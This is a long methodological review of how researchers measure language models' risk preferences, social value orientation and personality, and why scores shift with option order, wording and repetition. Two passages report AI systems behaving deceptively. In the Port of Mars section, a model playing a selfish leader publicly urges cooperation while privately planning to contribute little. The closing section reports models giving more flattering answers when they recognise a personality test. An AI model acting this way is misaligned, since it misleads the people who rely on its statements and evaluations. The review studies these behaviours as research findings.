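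They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. The standard deviation measures how much the return varies. The prompt asked for the preferred portfolio and ended with "I choose Option", so the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. For proprietary models, the researchers mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated choices. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

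$$V = \mu - r\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where a positive $r$ means that the model is risk averse. All twelve models had a positive $r$, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Imagine a choice between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The formula favors the safer portfolio if $r$ is above 4/580, or about 0.007. Ministral 3 8B, with an $r$ of 0.011, should choose the safer one, and Qwen 3 14B, with an $r$ of 0.003, should choose the riskier one.

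The models passed several tests of consistency. They always gave a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. But they did badly on two tests of whether irrelevant changes affect their choices.

In one test, options A and B were identical. A model with no preference between the labels should choose each half the time, but nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one label. In the other test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the original two, which should not affect the odds between those two. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into an 85–15 one.

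These failures matter because a preference is supposed to be about outcomes. If the gap between $u_A$ and $u_B$ changes when the portfolios stay the same, the logits can't simply be the values of the portfolios. People also violate the second condition, so that failure alone wouldn't show that models lack preferences. Choosing the same label almost every time is stronger evidence that they lack them.

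Buchanan and Foster reply that choosing by label loses nothing when the portfolios are identical. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels out the effect of any constant preference for one label. They conclude that the models' ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. This conclusion is reasonable for clear-cut choices, and it supports calling the models risk averse in this task.

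But economists learn most about a preference from choices between almost equally attractive options. For example, they estimate a responder's $\alpha$ from the lowest offer the responder will accept, where accepting and rejecting are worth the same to the responder. An irrelevant label or extra option can most easily change the choice there, and the researcher would then mistake its effect for envy.

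## Social value orientation

The standard measure of social value orientation records six choices, and the cost of helping the other person changes from one to the next, whereas a dictator game usually records one choice at one exchange rate. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced it as the slider measure, because people answer by marking a point on a line or moving a slider on a screen. Language models usually get the same six items with nine numbered or lettered options each.

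### From six choices to an angle

Murphy and colleagues started with four ways to divide points between two people, each ideal for a different kind of person. An altruist wants 50 points for themselves and 100 for the other person, and a prosocial person wants 85 for each. An individualist wants 100 for themselves and 50 for the other person. A competitor wants 85 for themselves and 15 for the other person, which puts them furthest ahead. Each item offers a range of divisions between two of these ideals, and the six items cover every pair.

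If $\bar{A}_s$ is the average number of points a respondent chooses for themselves and $\bar{A}_o$ the average for the other person, the score is

$$\text{SVO angle} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

The four ideals lie roughly on a circle centred at (50, 50), so the formula subtracts 50 from each average to measure the angle from that centre. Someone who averages 85 for themselves and 75 for the other person gets arctan(25/35), or about 35.5°, which is classed as prosocial.

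| Category | Limits | Angle of a perfectly consistent respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −16.26° |

The limits are halfway between the angles of neighbouring ideal respondents. Two categories have a range of ideal angles because some items leave the respondent indifferent. In one item, respondents get 85 points whatever they choose, so an individualist has no preference among the options. In another, the two payoffs always add up to 150, so someone who wants the largest total has no preference either.

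Someone who wants equal payoffs scores 37.48°, which is also within the range for someone who wants the largest total. The six main items therefore can't separate these two motives, and Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items that distinguish them.

The measure is reliable in people. When Murphy and colleagues retested 46 people after a week, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.92. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra gave it to a Dutch sample once a month for six months (*Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, 2022). Among the 230 people who answered every time, about 78% of the variation in angles came from lasting differences between them.

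The link with behaviour is weaker. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the measure and then play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The angle correlated with cooperation at 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in that choice.

### What a position habit scores

The tests with gambles and identical portfolios showed that some models choose an option because of its position or label. The score this habit would produce can be calculated from the published endpoints of the six items.

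| Item | First option (self, other) | Last option (self, other) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |
| Average | 78.3, 66.7 | 81.7, 58.3 |
| Angle | 30.5° | 14.7° |

The formula classifies a respondent who always picks the first option as prosocial and one who always picks the last as an individualist, even if neither considers the payoffs. Always picking the first option even produces a score that looks typical of humans, since the average angle in the Dutch sample was 28.4°.

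Averaging over both orders of the options doesn't solve this problem. A model that always picks the first option would average about 22.6°, just inside the prosocial category, and random answers centre on the same angle. A pure response bias therefore looks like mild concern for others, whereas on a balanced personality questionnaire it would average out to the midpoint of the scale.

The measure includes a check for this. Someone who always picks the first option prefers the altruist's ideal to the competitor's, the competitor's to the individualist's, and the individualist's to the altruist's. Always picking the last option produces the same cycle in reverse. Murphy and colleagues recommend checking for circular preferences, which only 2% of their respondents had. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues also excluded respondents whose average choices were less than 35 points from the centre of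 the circle, a sign of inconsistency. Always picking the first or last option gives an average about 33 points from the centre, so either habit would fail this check too. Together, the two checks removed about 14% of the responses in the Dutch study.

A weaker habit of choosing by position can pass both checks. An individualist who uses position only to break ties scores 7.8° if they pick the first option on the item where their own payoff is always 85, and −7.8° if they pick the last. Someone who wants the largest total can score 37.1° or 52.9°, depending on how they break ties. The category stays the same, but the difference of almost 16° is larger than the standard deviation in the Dutch sample (13.0°). A researcher who ranked models by their angles could easily mistake this for a difference in concern for others.

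### Assigning an orientation

Most studies that use social value orientation with language models tell the model which orientation to have. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asked eight models, including GPT-4, Claude and several small open models, to pretend to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or "hyper-competitive". The models then answered the six items, and the researchers checked how close each model's angle came to the assigned orientation. GPT-4 did best on all four orientations.

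The models generally matched the prosocial and altruistic targets better than the individualistic and competitive ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because developers try to prevent harmful text. But a model that ignored the instructions and always picked option A would produce the same order. Each score is 60 minus the distance between the model's angle and the target, so that model would score about 45 for prosocial, 33 for altruistic, 30 for individualistic and 17 for competitive. This doesn't show that the tested models ignored the instructions, but only scores above these figures can be evidence that they followed them.

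In one of their sample conversations, a model playing an altruist chose 85 coins for itself and 50 for the other person, then explained that it was giving the other person 85. The formula scores this misreading as selfishness.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) assigned angles to players in a much longer game, Port of Mars. Five settlers on Mars divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and collecting resources to earn points for themselves. If the infrastructure fails, the game ends and everyone loses. Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers. Each prompt explained the measure and gave the player an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°.

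The players mostly behaved as their angles would suggest. The −15° player spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the infrastructure, and the 60° player spent about 7. When players had the chance to gain points by damaging the infrastructure, the −15° player took it 60% of the time and the 60° player 20% of the time. The selfish strategy scored higher, averaging 10 points against 4.

Players' statements were a poorer guide to their behaviour. In one game, the −15° player was the leader and urged the others to put the settlement's survival first, but privately planned to contribute very little. Anyone who saw only the public discussion would have overestimated its concern for others.

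The settlement survived in 81% of these games, more often than in recent experiments with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that the prompts don't fully override. They also consider communication a possible explanation, and survival fell to 71% when they removed group discussions. Every player had an assigned angle, so these games didn't measure how cooperative the model would have been without one.

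Two other papers use the theory without testing a model's own orientation. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gives the leaders of a simulated fishing community an orientation angle and category in their prompts. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classifies the reasoning that models write while they share a resource, and finds that GPT-4o's reasoning is prosocial 87–88% of the time. Those labels describe how a model justifies its choices during the game, so they don't show whether an earlier test would predict those choices.

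### Conditioning models on human answers

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of assigned orientations. It uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75% of a pot. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. If nobody takes it in six turns, each player gets nothing in one version and 140 points in the other.

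The researchers had slider answers and game results from people, and tested whether models could reproduce the game results. They put one person's six slider choices into the system prompt, along with the resulting angle and category, and told the model to act accordingly. They did this for 56 different sets of human answers and weighted the results by how common each set was. They tested eight models with reasoning turned off: four versions of GPT-5, two versions of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B.

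Higher angles made the models more cooperative. According to the curve the researchers fitted to all eight models, a player at the third turn of the version with the fair ending takes the pot about 70% of the time when assigned an angle of 8° and about 35% of the time when assigned 37°. Conditioning also made the models' choices more like people's, reducing the average error by 36% in that version and by 25% in the other.

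The conditioned models often still matched human behaviour poorly. In the version where both players can end up with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did. In the version with the fair ending, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best, even though it mostly failed a comprehension test about the rules. A model can therefore match human behaviour well without understanding the game well.

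Both this study and Port of Mars show that models can turn a description of someone's priorities into roughly appropriate choices, which is useful for simulating people. But as with assigned personality traits, these choices don't reveal the model's own orientation. To validate a measure of that orientation, researchers have to measure the model's angle without assigning one, then test whether models with higher angles cooperate more in a different task.

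### Do models' own angles predict cooperation?

Saponara and colleagues also ran this test, which appears to be the only direct one so far. They gave the six main slider items to the same eight models without assigning an orientation, and found no link between the resulting angles and how the models played the centipede game by default.

Part of the problem may be that the angles were unstable. The researchers used two prompts, one asking the model to choose as a participant in an experiment and the other asking it to predict what a participant would choose. Angles tended to be higher when the models predicted someone else's choice. With the options in their standard order, GPT-5.4 was self-interested as a participant and prosocial as a predictor. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that a preference is unstable, because people can also expect others to be more generous than themselves.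 Even the participant prompt gives the model a role, so it may not reveal how the model would choose as an assistant.

The effect of option order is harder to excuse, because the available divisions stay the same. Reversing the options lowered the average angle of Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, as a preference for early options would, and raised that of GPT-5.4, as a preference for late options would. Choosing only by position would change the angle by 15.7°, and a weaker preference would change it by less.

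The models' average angles all lay between 8° and 37°, and both ends of that range are common human scores. This is weak evidence of a human-like orientation, since choosing answers by their position or at random also produces angles in that range. Saponara and colleagues calculated each model's distribution of angles from every possible combination of answers, including circular ones, so the usual checks did not remove these response patterns.

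Eight models are too few for the null result to rule out a link. With eight respondents, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A study would need about 135 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, which is what Murphy and colleagues found in people. The correlation could be stronger in models, since the researchers averaged over many answers instead of using one choice per respondent. But three of the eight models failed the comprehension test more than three-quarters of the time, which would tend to hide any link between their preferences and their play.

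Abels and colleagues found that 15 preference tests did not consistently predict models' play. The tests included slider-type choices, but the researchers combined these with the other tests to estimate preferences, so the result provides little evidence about whether the slider measure alone predicts play.

A model's choices in games may still help predict how it cooperates elsewhere. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that how 41 open models played economic games predicted how well teams of them carried out scientific tasks. Those games did not include the slider measure, so the result doesn't validate the angle that measure gives a model.

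## What happens when the wording changes or the test is repeated

When Saponara and colleagues reversed the order of the options in the slider measure, several models got different angles, even though the available divisions were the same. Such scores depend on the form of the test as well as on the model. Other studies report that models' scores are very stable. Researchers repeat tests in different ways, which explains some of the apparent conflict between these findings.

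### Four ways to repeat a test

| Repetition | What changes | What agreement between the scores rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Only the element of chance in choosing words | The score was a lucky draw |
| New conversation | The earlier messages the model can see | The answers depend on what came before them |
| Equivalent rewording | Phrasing, layout or order, but not meaning | The score depends on an incidental feature of the prompt |
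| New model version | The weights | The score applies only to the old version |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the same prompt to check test-retest reliability and using equivalent wordings to check parallel-forms reliability, with a new session for each run so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

If the respondent is the deployed system, a new version with new weights is a new respondent, so a different score is not a measurement error. But such changes limit how long a published score remains useful. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a Big Five inventory every two weeks for about four months, and its scores stayed stable across two versions. Developers also update models without announcing it, so a researcher who uses the same model name twice may be testing different weights.

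### Why temperature zero says little about stability

Suppose a model gives the answer "4" a probability of 51% and the answer "3" a probability of 49%. At temperature zero it will answer 4 every time, so running the prompt a hundred times gives no more information than running it once. If a trivial rewording changes the probabilities to 49% and 51%, the model will answer 3 every time. Repeating either prompt would make the model look perfectly stable, even though the rewording changed its answer by a whole point.

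If the model sampled its answers in proportion to these probabilities, its average answer would fall only from 3.51 to 3.49. Temperature zero can therefore hide variation between runs and exaggerate the effect of wording on a single item. Perfect repeatability is also easy to achieve, since a model that answers 3 to every item has it.

Even at temperature zero, commercial services still vary in their answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the small numerical differences that arise when the same model runs on different hardware or processes different numbers of requests at once. These differences hardly affected probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers are therefore most likely to change when the model's top options are nearly tied,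 whether the test is repeated or reworded.

### More runs can't replace more wordings

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, separates these sources of variation. We can write the score of model $m$ with wording $w$ on run $r$ as

$$X_{mwr} = \mu + M_m + W_w + I_{mw} + \varepsilon_{mwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how far the model differs from other models on average, $W_w$ is the effect a wording has on all models, $I_{mw}$ is the additional effect it has on this model, and $\varepsilon_{mwr}$ is random variation. If a wording raises every model's score by half a point, the ranking of the models stays the same. A wording can change the ranking only if it affects some models more than others.

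If a researcher averages over $n_w$ wordings with $n_r$ runs of each, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_I^2/n_w + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/(n_w n_r)}$$

Suppose that $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ are both 0.04 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 0.02. A hundred runs of one wording give a reliability of 0.50. The same number of questions, split into ten runs of each of ten wordings, gives 0.90. A researcher who used one wording might not notice the low reliability, because a second batch of a hundred runs would agree with the first almost perfectly.

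*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that when models grade language learners' answers, agreement between runs shows only what would happen with the same prompt and the same model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging can't remove the effect of anything the researcher keeps fixed, such as the temperature or the scoring method.

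### The same game in forty stories

Portability is how well a pattern of choices found under one description of a problem holds under another description with the same payoffs. Tianjia Dong, Nadav Kunievsky and James Evans measured it in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They used seven games and 40 alternative descriptions of each, most written by ChatGPT. In the dictator game, for example, the money might be a surprise bonus or leftover project budget, while the possible transfers stay the same. GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models played all seven games, and DeepSeek-R1 played three.

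The researchers fitted a regression to the model's choices under some of the descriptions, using the numbers in the game, such as the sum to be divided, as predictors. They then used it to predict the model's choices under a description they had left out. For comparison, they fitted a second regression to the choices under that description. If the description makes no difference, both regressions should give the same predictions, apart from sampling error.

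They compared the two with total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, it is

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The distance between two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. If $P$ gives 70% to A and 30% to B, and $Q$ gives 40% to A and 60% to B, the distance is 0.3. In this study, each outcome pairs the predicted choice, sorted into one of up to 20 bins, with the choice the model actually made.

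| Game | Possible choices | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two lotteries | 2 | 0.052 |
| Two-player games with two actions each | 2 | about 0.20 |
| Guessing a multiple of the average guess | Up to 51 | about 0.20 |
| Public goods (contributing to a shared pool) | Up to 2,001 | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | Up to 200,001 | 0.480 |
| Dictator | Up to 2,001 | 0.525 |
| Trust | Up to 10,001 | 0.525 |

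The average over all games and the four main models was 0.349. Dong and colleagues conclude that portability is worst in games that prompt thoughts about fairness and cooperation.

The 0.349 is a worst-case bound, not the share of choices that changed. For any score between 0 and 1 calculated from the predictions and choices, the two regressions will give averages at most 0.349 apart. The score someone cares about might hardly differ.

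The measure is also very sensitive to small shifts. Suppose a model gives exactly half in the dictator game under the new description, but the regression fitted to other descriptions predicts 48%. With sums between $250 and $2,000, as in the study, about half of the predictions would fall into a different bin, and the distance would be about 0.5. A difference of two percentage points would thus produce a distance close to the reported average for this game.

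With only two choices, the same small shift would mostly cancel out, because for each prediction that leaves a bin, another with the same actual choice usually enters it. The social games may therefore score badly partly because they allow so many answers. The prediction method also affects the result. When the researchers replaced the linear regression with a random forest, a more flexible method, the average distance rose to 0.611, although the models' choices were the same.

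Other results in the study show more clearly how far choices moved. Predictions based on other descriptions had errors about 3% larger than the benchmark's when models answered immediately, and about 1% larger when they reasoned first. Adding the description each model had seen to the regression explained another 7.6% of the variation in immediate answers and 3.4% with reasoning, equivalent to typical shifts in the average choice of about 0.28 and 0.18 standard deviations. These figures suggest a moderate effect, though they may be somewhat too low, because random variation inflates both sets of errors and the regression only detects descriptions that raise or lower all choices by the same amount.

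Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The improvement was largest in the two-action games, at about 80%, but the distance increased by about 21% in the ultimatum game. Most of the reasoning in that game mentioned fairness, so the models may have considered more carefully what would be fair in the particular story.

It could be quite sensible for a model to change its answer when the story changes. In two of the published ultimatum game stories, the player divides a research grant or a book advance with a collaborator who helped with the work. The payoffs have the same structure, but the fair share may differ between the two. Whether a model should ignore the story depends on whether the person relying on it cares only about the payoffs.

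### Changing the form and changing the content

The SILICA benchmark separates changes that add no information from changes that do. Bin Tareaf (2026) used it in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* to test twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Copies of each model played one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, three bargaining games and a number-choosing game. In another game, 24 copies had to agree on a name for something.

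Before changing anything, Bin Tareaf compared the models with people. A model counted as matching people if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within a margin set in advance, such as five percentage points for ultimatum offers.

| Behaviour | Human level | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution to the public good | About 50% of the endowment | 8 of 11 |
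| Last contribution, after ten rounds | About 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator giving | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |

Even the eight matches are weak evidence of human-like cooperation, because the human level is half, and a model could match it by picking the obvious number. Two of the eight models contributed almost exactly half in every run, as they would if they were doing this. People's contributions usually fall over the ten rounds, but seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start.

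Bin Tareaf then changed one feature of the games at a time. Some changes affected only how information was presented, such as putting a character description in a table or reversing the order of the two actions. These had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Other changes affected what the players knew or how they had to decide, and these had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

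Changes in a model's choices are often reasonable when the content of the prompt changes. If the prompt describes a player as self-interested, we would expect the model to cooperate less. A player can infer from the labels "acting fairly" and "exploiting" how others might see each action, and a player who remembers fewer rounds knows less about the opponent. Considerate people also act differently in different situations, and we don't conclude from this that they have no character.

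Some of the changes classed as content add no information about the game. For example, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Thinking longer can be a good reason to change a decision, but the researcher then has to choose which of the two answers represents the model's disposition.

Changes in behavior are harder to justify when only the form of the prompt changes. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 40, although the wording and payoffs stayed the same. Repeating only the original prompt would have made Qwen3-14B look reliably cooperative, because it cooperated in 85% of rounds, with a standard deviation of only 8 points across 30 runs.

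Most changes of form had no significant effect, but the study could have missed modest shifts because most of the changed versions had only ten runs for each model and the correction for multiple tests was strict. Results from small open models also don't show how sensitive the leading commercial systems are. New versions of a model can behave very differently. In the benchmark, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while the later Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them.

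### Recognisable profiles and shifting answers

The questionnaire study by Shao and colleagues provides some of the best evidence for stability. The models answered each of 157 items in a separate conversation, and most gave very similar answers from run to run in both English and Chinese.

Shao and colleagues calculated this reliability across the items answered by one model. A model that always accepts statements about fairness and always rejects statements about cruelty will score highly, and so would nine models with identical answers. The researchers' success in identifying models from their answers is more informative, because it requires the models to differ. Including which items a model left unanswered raised the accuracy only slightly, to about 84%, but those items alone identified the model 67–78% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38% of items, even after five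 attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

Identifying a model across languages is a harder test, because translation changes every word of an item. A program trained on English answers could identify which model gave the Chinese answers up to 78% of the time. When it was trained on Chinese answers and tested on English ones, it was right up to 73% of the time. Both figures are far above chance, so something about each model's answers survives translation. It isn't necessarily a trait, because a response bias or a habit of refusing certain items could survive too.

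The models tended to score higher on loyalty and respect for authority in Chinese than in English, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. Shao and colleagues also reworded the prompt in both languages without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4's answers changed little, while some other models' changed more. But the researchers used the first wording in April 2026 and the second in June, so updates to the models could explain part of these changes.

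*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* found that stability also depends on the subject of the questionnaire. Twenty-two models took 11 inventories in Russian, with three runs at each of four temperature settings. Scores on general personality inventories were very stable, but scores for anxiety and depression varied much more, just as people's symptoms change more than their personality traits. However, the study measured variability by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which inflates it for low scores. For example, four scores of 0 and one score of 1 give a variability of 224%, which is also the highest figure for any of DeepSeek-R1's scales. All the runs used the same prompt, so the study didn't test whether rewording it would change either kind of score.

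Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions about opinions and values from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and had the models reply with either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries.

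The models ran at temperature zero, where a small change in probabilities can switch the answer if two options are nearly tied. This probably inflated the number of questions on which answers changed. It explains the average shift less convincingly, because these switches should go in both directions and partly cancel out.

Khan and colleagues found similar effects when the models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Changing the rating scale from four points to five or six significantly affected ratings on five of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating affected three, as did asking the model to judge as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, although these roles might reasonably lead to different judgments.

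Personality scores have the same problem. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than two million responses from 25 open models. Changing the order of the questions shifted scores considerably, and even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Letting models reason or see their earlier answers sometimes made the scores more variable. Scores were about as unstable on questionnaires adapted for language models as on the human ones, so unsuitable questions can't be the whole explanation. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but questionnaire answers alone can't establish that, because the instability could come from how models handle questionnaires.

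*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) likewise found that four models were more sensitive than people to reworded items, and that their answers varied more when they repeated the same test. The retest comparison is somewhat unfair, because people can remember what they answered last time, while a model in a new conversation can't.

Models can have recognisable profiles even when their scores are unstable. A program that identifies models can use the pattern across 157 answers, in which many small differences add up. An agreeableness score reduces about ten of those answers to a single number. Suppose a new format raises one model's agreeableness by half a point and lowers another's by the same amount. Their ranking may reverse, but the program can still identify each model from the rest of the pattern. In the equation, the models differ from one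 another ($M_m$), but the wording also affects each of them differently ($I_{mw}$).

*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models had reproducible Big Five profiles under neutral conditions, but that their scores changed when the prompt placed them in particular locations or events. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that the evidence on reliability is mixed and depends on the construct, the format, the prompt and the model. Calling a model's personality scores stable therefore makes little sense without saying what the researcher changed.

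### When a stable score measures the wrong thing

A result can replicate and still depend on whether the question forces a choice. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking by nationality when they made the model choose between pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added "no preference" as a midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

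Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice created the apparent preference. That is plausible, but the neutral answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats all lives equally. It may have a weak preference that only a forced choice reveals, or it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. We couldn't find out which explanation is right by repeating either version.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients from published cases and fill in an eating disorder questionnaire, so their scores could be compared with the patients' published scores. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 independent runs gave the same answer. In five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2–4% of their average. Yet the scores did not match the published ones and tended to be too high. More runs would not have corrected this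 error, because the models were repeating it.

Stable self-reports can also hide a change in behaviour. In *Stable Personas*, the strongest characters became less pronounced over time. Observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character, while the models' average self-report score rose by only 0.2 points.

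## Memorised questionnaires and familiar games

A model can also give stable answers because the test was in its training data. Personality questionnaires, their scoring rules and thousands of papers that cite them are online, and developers train models on much of what is online. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. Contamination can give a model the correct answers to an exam, but a personality questionnaire has no correct answers, so it is less obvious how contamination would change a model's score.

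Part of the difficulty is that people use the word for several different claims about a model.

| Claim | How to test it | Could a model pass without having seen the test? |
|---|---|---|
| It can recall an item's words | Ask it to recite or complete the item | Only by lucky guessing |
| It knows what an item measures | Ask it to name the trait | Yes, by understanding the item |
| It can produce a chosen score | Give it a target score | Yes, by understanding the item and the scale |
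| Its ordinary answers depend on what it knows about the test | Compare its answers to familiar and unfamiliar versions | Not if they depend on recalling the words |

A model's ordinary score is misleading only if the claim about its ordinary answers is true. Most of the evidence concerns the other three.

### What models know about four questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and on questionnaires about values, moral foundations and "dark" traits. They gave each model five tasks.

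| Task | Average | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number and the questionnaire's name (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | 25% |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 with five traits |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 on a five-point scale |
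| Choose the option that produces a target score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 on a five-point scale |

The baselines for naming traits, scoring options and hitting targets are the results of random guessing. For example, the targets were the lowest, middle and highest scores, and a random answer on a five-point scale misses these by 2, 1.2 and 2 points on average, or 1.73 overall. The baseline for item wording is the similarity between an item and a short definition of its trait. The average of 0.31 means a typical model's attempt was no closer to the real item than a general description of the trait would be.

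Guessing keywords has no obvious chance level, so Han and colleagues used the tenth percentile of the 21 models' scores as the baseline, which averages 25% over the four questionnaires. If even the weakest models had memorised some items, this baseline is too high. The task is also easier when the rest of the item gives more clues. The values questionnaire consists of short portraits of people, and models correctly filled in 57% of its keywords, compared with 31–35% on the other three questionnaires.

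Some leading models have clearly memorised the Big Five questionnaire, even though the average for item wording suggests that models in general have not. When another model graded recitations of the items on a six-point scale, GPT-5 averaged 5.74, which is close to word for word, while most models scored below 2. A model can also refuse to recite items it remembers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 98.5% of the time but filled in 73% of the items' keywords. A model that knew all 44 items but not their numbers would also do badly at reciting them.

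The 0.94 for naming traits is much weaker evidence of contamination. The prompt listed the possible traits, and a competent reader who had never seen the questionnaire could match "I worry about things" to neuroticism. This result should be compared with how well models classify new items that can't be in their training data, rather than with random guessing.

Hitting a target score doesn't require memory either. The prompt named the trait and reminded the model to allow for reverse-keyed items, so the model only had to work out which answer indicates more of the trait. Qwen3-14B filled in 21% of the Big Five keywords, and when it tried to write out the items, its versions were less similar to the originals than the trait definitions were. Yet it missed its targets by an average of 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in 67% of the keywords and scored every option correctly, but missed its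 targets by 0.46. Across all 21 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.33 between keyword recall and error size, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample.

Han and colleagues conclude that models can strategically adjust their answers to reach a particular score. The study showed that models can do this when asked, but didn't test whether they do it when a researcher simply gives them the questionnaire. Knowing how a test works doesn't by itself invalidate the result, since a psychologist who teaches the Big Five can still fill in the inventory honestly.

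### More flattering answers to a recognisable test

If models use what they know about personality tests, their answers should change when the test is easier to recognise. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues first showed this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of one to 20 items and presented each batch in a new conversation.

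GPT-4's answers became more flattering on every trait as the batches grew. When the batch size increased from one to 20, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on the five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. All the other models' answers also became more flattering when the batch size increased from one to ten, by between 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3.

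A tendency to agree can't explain this, because it would have raised neuroticism along with the other traits. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, the change shrank by about half. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which is evidence against recall of the exact wording as the cause, although paraphrased items are still easy to recognise as part of a personality test.

Larger batches make the test easier to recognise, but they also lengthen the prompt and allow the model to make its answers consistent with one another. The most informative result therefore comes from single items. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers to single items became more flattering by about as much as when it was given five items together. Identifying the test in the prompt was apparently enough to cause this shift.

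Models that recognised the test more easily also tended to change their answers more, but the relationship was weak. Given five items, Claude 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only 45% of the time. Yet one of the two Claude 3 models changed its answers by 0.29 standard deviations, less than GPT-3.5's 0.48, while the other changed its answers by 0.62.

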